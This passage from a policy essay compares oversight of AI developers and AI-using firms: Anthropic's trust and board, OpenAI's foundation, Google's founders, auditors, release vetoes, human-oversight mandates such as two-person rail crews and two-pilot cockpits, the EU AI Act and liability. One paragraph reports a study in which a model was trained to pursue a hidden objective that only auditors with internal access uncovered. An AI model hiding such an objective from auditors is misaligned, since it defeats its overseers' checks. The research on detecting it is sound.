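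The trust has less power than its majority suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that it has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. For one of its four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or its decision to remove one without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven board seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

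Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent but exempt companies under this kind of control, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

The employees' vote is a real check because it involves many people whom neither the trustees nor the founders can easily deceive. But employees often own shares, so they may side with whoever promises faster growth. And if Anthropic automates its own work, it will have fewer employees, and managers will decide who remains.

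One of the trust's seats on Anthropic's board had been vacant since May, which left the trust's appointees with three of the six votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force in early October. The trust was created to hold management to the company's mission, but because of the vacancy, its appointees could not have outvoted management at that point.

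### Who can see what?

Outsiders could learn little about the trust before the company went public. As loops noted, the agreement that governs it and a separate agreement that might bind its votes were both secret. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on October 22 that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

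The trustees get more information than the public does. Anthropic has to warn them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. They include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and their chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. Mowshowitz describes them as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They choose their own successors, so no outsider can remove a trustee who stops paying attention.

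It is less clear who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's management leave that decision to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gives a safety body more explicit power. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general, an elected official who also supervises the state's charities. The public therefore has indirect influence over OpenAI that it doesn't have over Anthropic.

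In ordinary cases, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from an internal advisory group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a non-profit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that in their position it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

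Google has the most conventional structure of the three. Its parent company, Alphabet, has no trust or foundation above its board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so together they can choose the whole board. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they lose those votes as they sell the shares. Committees at Google DeepMind review its models, but their members are mostly employees, who answer to the managers whose products they assess.

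| | Who chooses the directors | Who outside management could stop a release | Who could remove those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four and the founders three | The board | The trust and the founders, with an employee vote possible over one seat |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The foundation's safety committee, or the commercial board | The foundation's board |
| Google | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders hold most votes | Alphabet's board | The same two founders, if they agree |

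Users have no vote in these companies' governance structures, and neither do people whose insurance claims or loan applications the companies' models decide. The structures protect the companies' missions from investors to different degrees, but none replaces the public's ability to regulate the companies from outside.

### Would many developers be safer than a few?

A few large firms are easier to inspect than many small ones. When deregulation brought in many new airlines, the government had too few inspectors to keep up with them. Five AI developers with offices, bank accounts and well-known executives would be easier to watch than 500. They would also be easier to sue, and large firms can usually pay more in damages. If a developer with $50 million in assets causes $1 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most 5% of their losses, even if they win.

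Wide access to powerful AI is also dangerous, because more organisations could misuse it. Suppose each organisation with a model that could help design a weapon has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it. With five such organisations, the chance that at least one does so is 0.5% a year. With 1,000, it is 63%. Concentration looks safer in this calculation only because every misuse is treated as equally harmful. A company that dominated the market could do far more with its model than one laboratory among a thousand, and other organisations would be less able to defend themselves.

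The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that power will concentrate in this way. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, he notes that people can already copy good AI models cheaply, so he expects ownership to be widely spread. He adds that any individual has always been almost powerless against a society united against them, but this rarely matters because the powerful seldom collude. He says rich people don't collude much, especially across borders, and he thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to either. His view is a poor argument for protecting a few firms, because protection would weaken the conditions it depends on. A licence that limited entry would reduce the number of owners, and permitted coordination would give rivals a lawful reason to meet and plan together.

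*The Intelligence Curse* proposes three steps to reduce both dangers. The first is to prevent catastrophes with technology that makes AI safer and society harder to attack without requiring central control. The others are to spread AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and to make institutions more democratic. This would be better than choosing between a few powerful companies and many reckless ones, but it requires defences to improve quickly enough. Anyone who thinks they won't has a reason to accept some concentration for a time. Drago, a co-author, has a commercial interest in this approach as a founder of Workshop Labs, which develops privacy-preserving AI.

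### One Western project?

The extreme form of concentration would be a single project to build AGI for the United States and its allies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024, also published by Forethought) compares this with leaving the work to several companies. A merger would end the race between Western developers, which would make a catastrophe less likely in most of the race models. It might also let the government concentrate its security experts on protecting one project.

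Both gains are uncertain. China could respond to a government-backed project by racing harder, or by trying to steal the project's secrets sooner, while its security was still weak. Hadshar and Davidson think the project could make security better or worse.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralising AI development in a single project, mainly because of the power that project would have. When there are several companies, they can offer customers an alternative, notice one another's abuses and turn to the government for help. A single project would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, and would be closely tied to the government that ought to restrain it. They also think that good design matters a great deal under either arrangement, so a well-governed single project could be better than a badly governed group of companies.

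The main question is whether a careless race or an abuse of power is the greater danger. Someone who accepts Gan's 75% chance of catastrophe with three racing developers might accept much more concentration to lower it. If the starting risk were 5%, a merger would reduce it by much less but create the same temptation to abuse power. Protecting two or three firms is a compromise between these positions, and its value depends on whether the firms keep watching one another or form an alliance.

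### Who should set the pace?

A slower race could also let a few executives decide how fast everyone's AI improves. Karpf objects to any company head having this role. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He would rather see government agencies enforce the law. He notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

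Anthropic's share filing gives this objection some support. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic presents AI that builds better AI as the core of its business plan and expects to lose to rivals without it. The company's leaders therefore have a strong financial interest in where any speed limit is set. However, someone has to propose a limit, and the developers know most about what their models can do. Companies could reasonably supply the evidence while officials who answer to voters choose the limit. Officials would still depend on the companies' information, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

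### Which safeguards have worked elsewhere?

Outside auditors are the most popular safeguard, but Karpf expects them to fail without government enforcement. Banks accept resident supervisors because the law requires them to, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. Karpf notes that Anthropic has advertised jobs paying about $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, an outside evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

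A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that better rules can make auditors more honest. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could assign and pay AI evaluators in the same way, but their work would be harder to recheck because no instrument measures whether a human reviewer has real control over an AI system.

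Auditors need access as well as independence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. An outside auditor with the access of an ordinary customer might therefore miss a secret loyalty. The experiment was small, and the researchers did not try to defeat the auditors as a dishonest developer would.

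Another safeguard is to give several bodies the right to stop a release. If three bodies each have a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and judge it independently, the chance that at least one stops it is 94%. If all three rely on the same report from the developer, the chance may be no better than 60%. Extra vetoes also block more safe models. If each body wrongly blocks 5% of them, the three together block 14%. OpenAI's boards overlap, which is a reason to doubt that its bodies are independent. The events of 2023 also suggest that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the right to make.

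Public reporting costs less but has a mixed record. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an early study found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that this result did not hold up. Where grades do work, they work partly because diners can go elsewhere. Customers of a protected AI firm often can't switch, so reports on its oversight would need to reach a regulator or court with the power to act on them.

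A time limit on protection would give lawmakers a regular chance to withdraw it, but they can also extend the limit. In 1998, after lobbying by Disney and other companies, Congress added 20 years to existing copyrights, including many that would soon have expired. Other limits do take effect. The antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025, ten years after Congress created it, and lawmakers revived it only temporarily that November. It lapsed during a budget dispute, so companies lost a useful protection even though lawmakers had not decided it was no longer needed.

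A time limit also weakens the incentive that protection was supposed to create. With a permanent licence, a yearly chance above 3.75% of losing it was enough to stop the reviewing insurer from dismissing its reviewers. With five years left, the licence's remaining rents would be worth about $152 million, and the chance would have to exceed 10%. In the last year, it would have to exceed 41%. A regulator could offset this by taking a large deposit from the insurer at the start and returning it at the end only if the reviewers had kept real control throughout.

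## Can rules that bind every firm keep oversight without protecting any?

If a rule makes every firm in a market pay for human oversight, none can undercut the others by leaving it out, and customers cover the cost through the price. Firms then don't need profits above the competitive level to fund oversight. A firm protected from competition can fund it from such profits, but someone then has to watch what else the firm does with its money and position.

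### Two firms before and after a rule

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and demand is again P = 100 − Q. Either firm can make a unit for 40 without human oversight or for 50 with it.

| Situation | Unit costs | Price | Who makes the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, one firm keeps oversight | 50 and 40 | Just under 50 | The firm without oversight |
| No rule, neither keeps it | 40 and 40 | 40 | Both, without oversight |
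| Rule binds both | 50 and 50 | 50 | Both, with oversight |
| Rule binds both, but a foreign rival is exempt | 50, 50 and 40 | Just under 50 | The foreign rival, without oversight |

Under the rule, neither firm earns a rent and both survive. If both had already dropped oversight, the rule raises the price from 40 to 50, and customers pay an extra 500 a year for the 50 units they still buy. If only one had dropped it, that firm was selling 50 units at just under 50 and making a profit of about 500. The rule then hardly changes the price, and that 500 goes to oversight instead of the owners.

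The exempt rival takes every customer without anyone breaking the law. The two domestic firms close, and the oversight their reviewers provided ends. To prevent this, a government has to apply the rule to everything sold in the country, wherever the seller is based, or charge the rival 10 per unit at the border.

A domestic firm can also gain an exempt rival's advantage by cheating. Each firm sells 25 units under the rule, so one that secretly dismissed its reviewers would save 250 a year. If inspectors had a one in five chance of catching it, the fine would have to exceed 1,250, the firm's entire yearly revenue, to deter cheating. However, an honest competitor has a strong reason to report a cheat that is taking its customers.

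### Two people on every train

American freight railroads are a test case for such a rule against automation. By the 1990s, the average crew was down to two people, usually an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) required at least two crew members on most trains.

The rule has exceptions. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, and can start new ones that carry no hazardous materials, if they notify the FRA and follow extra safety rules. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, and to get it they must submit a risk assessment, wait for public comments and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

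Eight railroads and trade associations sued over the Federal Railroad Administration's two-person crew rule. On August 11, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule two to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The railroads' associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*.

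The FRA argued that a second person catches mistakes, sets hand brakes and takes over if the driver falls ill. It pointed out that some trains are now nearly three miles long and that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Automatic braking systems prevent some collisions, but the FRA listed eight safety tasks that conductors perform and these systems don't. A former engineer testified that when a small child on the track ignored the horn and bell, his conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and saved the child.

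The railroads replied that no data showed one-person crews to be less safe. The FRA had said the same in 2019, when it withdrew an earlier version of the rule. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, says in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely. In 2013, a runaway oil train with a one-person crew killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the crew's size had contributed. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote in dissent that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two.

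The judges ruled only on whether the agency had acted reasonably, not on whether two people are safer. The majority held that the agency did not have to wait for enough crashes to produce statistics.

The two sides also disagree about the rule's cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork, and counted no wages because the largest railroads already put two people on their main-line trains. The railroads said their biggest loss would be the wages they could otherwise have saved, and Branch agreed that the FRA should have counted them. The rule costs little and prevents nothing if no railroad would have removed the second person, but both its cost and its benefit could be large if many would have.

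Trucks compete with railroads for freight, but a crew rule for trains does not require trucks to keep their drivers. According to a study submitted by the railroads' association, automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labour costs. Freight could therefore move to trucks with nobody on board even if every railroad obeyed the law.

The rule has also depended on who was in office. The FRA proposed it in 2016, abandoned it under the first Trump administration and revived it under President Biden, though the second Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union, BLET, wants Congress to write the requirement into law and specify a certified engineer and a certified conductor. Its president distinguishes "protecting a number" from protecting the qualified people who do the work. A rule about human review of AI would need to make the same distinction, because a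 firm could meet a headcount requirement with people who cannot judge the decisions they review.

### Two pilots in every cockpit

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to relax the rule during cruise so that one pilot can fly while the other sleeps. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that Airbus and Dassault see this as a way to cope with pilot shortages and give crews more rest on long flights. Pilots' groups object.

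The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned research on the idea and concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It was concerned about undetected illness, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the lack of cross-checks and the pilot's need to use the toilet.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe how these problems could combine. A lone pilot would fly for two hours or more at a time, which is about as long as healthy pilots go between toilet breaks. A sleeping colleague may need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly. In a simulation, a second pilot took about 90 seconds on average to notice that the first was incapacitated, and the sensors that might do this instead are less reliable. In one simulator session, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion,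 and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot came back.

The evidence is mixed. Crews in the simulator handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been woken, though few crews took part. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of all the systems they plan to build. EASA therefore concludes that nobody has shown the change to be safe, which is weaker than finding it dangerous.

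The second pilot may also cost airlines less than the dispute suggests. Rutten and colleagues expect that flying with one pilot awake would require expensive new equipment and training, and would not save money unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts. They found no sign that regulators would allow this.

EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Until then, it wants manufacturers to try new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots, and it needs evidence from those flights before it will consider removing a pilot (Gilbert, 2025, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*). A regulator could treat AI the same way by requiring insurers to run an automated checker alongside their reviewers for several years before asking to dismiss the reviewers.

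Both transport rules put the burden of proof on the firm that wants to remove a person. This keeps people in place while the evidence is uncertain, but only until a machine passes the test. Because the rules protect safety, a railroad that proves one person is as safe as two may dismiss the other. A law meant to keep people in control of AI would have to require their involvement even if the AI made fewer mistakes alone.

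### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring human control. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or set health insurance prices.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override their decisions and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

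Article 26 requires deploying firms to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Firms must also monitor the system, and suspend its use and report it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. These duties are close to the definition of real control, although the article sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum time per decision.

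Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Firms had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready. Because of the delay, Europe has no results yet to show whether the mandate works.

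The Act also leaves gaps. It lists the pricing of health insurance as high-risk but not private insurers' decisions on claims, so the two invented insurers could probably keep or dismiss their reviewers as they liked. Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, including those that firms build with a frontier model, and not to a frontier model by itself.

Penalties may be too low where oversight is expensive. A large firm that breaches these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. If the reviewing insurer charges $600 a policy, it takes in $600 million a year, so 3% would be $18 million. Dismissing its reviewers would save $15 million a year. Even if the Act covered claims and every fine were the maximum, the insurer would gain by cheating unless its chance of being caught each year were above 83%. Authorities can also order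 a firm to stop using a system, which could cost it far more.

### Can the required overseers catch mistakes?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares the assumptions behind 41 such policies with research on how people use automated advice. Green concludes that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that requiring it therefore makes a faulty system look safe and lets the agency that bought it blame a junior official when the system fails.

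Newer experiments mostly support him. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced misclassified more than half of those mammograms.

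The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, published in 2025. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

Other results are less discouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no general tendency to defer to algorithms in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. If the AI is usually better, letting a person overrule it may lead to more mistakes.

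Those averages count every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI in a few ordinary cases may still be worth having if they stop it during a rare and serious failure. Short experiments seldom include such failures. People may also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone to appeal to.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and present evidence that its overseers can do their job, and the public would then review the case. An insurer could provide this evidence by testing its reviewers on planted claims, the same kind of test suggested earlier for a utility. A mandate that required a minimum score would be harder to satisfy with a nominal sign-off than one that required only trained staff, but it would cost more to enforce.

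### Making it expensive to drop oversight

Liability can encourage oversight without requiring it. In a hypothetical case, oversight costs a firm 250 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. If an accident does 10,000 in harm and the firm has to pay for all of it, oversight saves the firm an expected 400 a year, so the firm keeps it. If the firm has only 2,000 in assets, it can lose no more than that, so oversight saves an expected 80 a year and the firm drops it.

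Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full 10,000 would charge about 500 a year without oversight and 100 with it, plus its own expenses, so the firm would again save money by keeping its reviewers. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the oversight is real. Insurers also have few past accidents from which to estimate the risk of AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from business policies.

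Liability also depends on which harms the law covers. From December 9, 2026, new European rules on defective products treat software, including AI, as a product, so people it injures can seek compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The rules cover injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses. If an AI system wrongly refused a patient's claim, the patient would have to rely on other laws.

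### How do these tools compare with protection?

| | Uniform mandate | Liability and insurance | Protection from competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Customers, for the cost of oversight | Customers, through premiums, and victims who cannot prove their case | Customers, for oversight and for the owners' rents |
| Who enforces it? | Inspectors | Courts and insurers | The firm's owners, unless a regulator sets conditions |
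| What happens across borders? | It works if it covers foreign sellers | Victims may struggle to collect from a firm with no local assets | The government has to keep foreign sellers out |
| Where does power gather? | With the regulator, and with large firms if compliance is expensive | With insurers, to some extent | With the protected firms |

Customers can pay much less under a mandate than under an unregulated monopoly. In the example, the mandate raises the price from 40 to 50. An unregulated monopoly with the same unit cost of 50 would charge 75. It would sell 25 units, spend 250 on oversight and keep 625 as profit, but nothing would oblige it to keep spending the 250.

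A mandate depends more on inspectors than protecting a firm from competition does, if the protected firm's owners want oversight. Those owners would keep their reviewers even if nobody checked, while a competitive firm with no spare profit might be tempted to cheat to survive. Deregulated airlines mostly kept their precautions under federal safety rules, but claims that an insurer's reviewers never read would be harder to detect than a crash.

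Borders weaken such rules less for firms that deploy AI than for frontier developers. The AI Act applies to foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use the systems' output, so a foreign lender could not legally avoid it by running its software elsewhere. But European firms also sell in countries with no such rule. There they would have to compete against rivals with a unit cost of 40, or drop human review for foreign customers only. A European or American mandate on the pace of research would leave a developer abroad free to continue, even if it later had to meet conditions to sell its models.

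### When compliance thins out the market

A mandate can create the concentration it was meant to avoid. Suppose a rule requires every insurer to run a record-keeping and testing system that costs $3 million a year. That is $3 per customer for an insurer with a million customers and $60 for one with 50,000. The smaller insurer would have to merge or close, which would give the remaining insurers more market power.

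Something like this happened after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson and colleagues (2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week, websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%, and the market became 17% more concentrated because they were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, including Google and Facebook. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

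Lawmakers usually respond by going easier on small firms. The AI Act caps their fines at a lower level, and the train rule lets small railroads use one-person crews with much less paperwork than large railroads need. But every exemption from oversight itself brings back a rival with lower costs. If a small insurer could skip human review, it could charge $585 and grow until it reached the size limit. A large insurer could also split itself into several small ones to qualify for the exemption.

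Reducing the fixed cost is safer than exempting small firms from the rule. A regulator could publish free testing software and let small insurers share a pool of qualified reviewers, so that each insurer paid roughly in proportion to the number of decisions it made. The reviewers would answer to the pool rather than to a single insurer, which would make it harder for any insurer to pressure them into approving everything.
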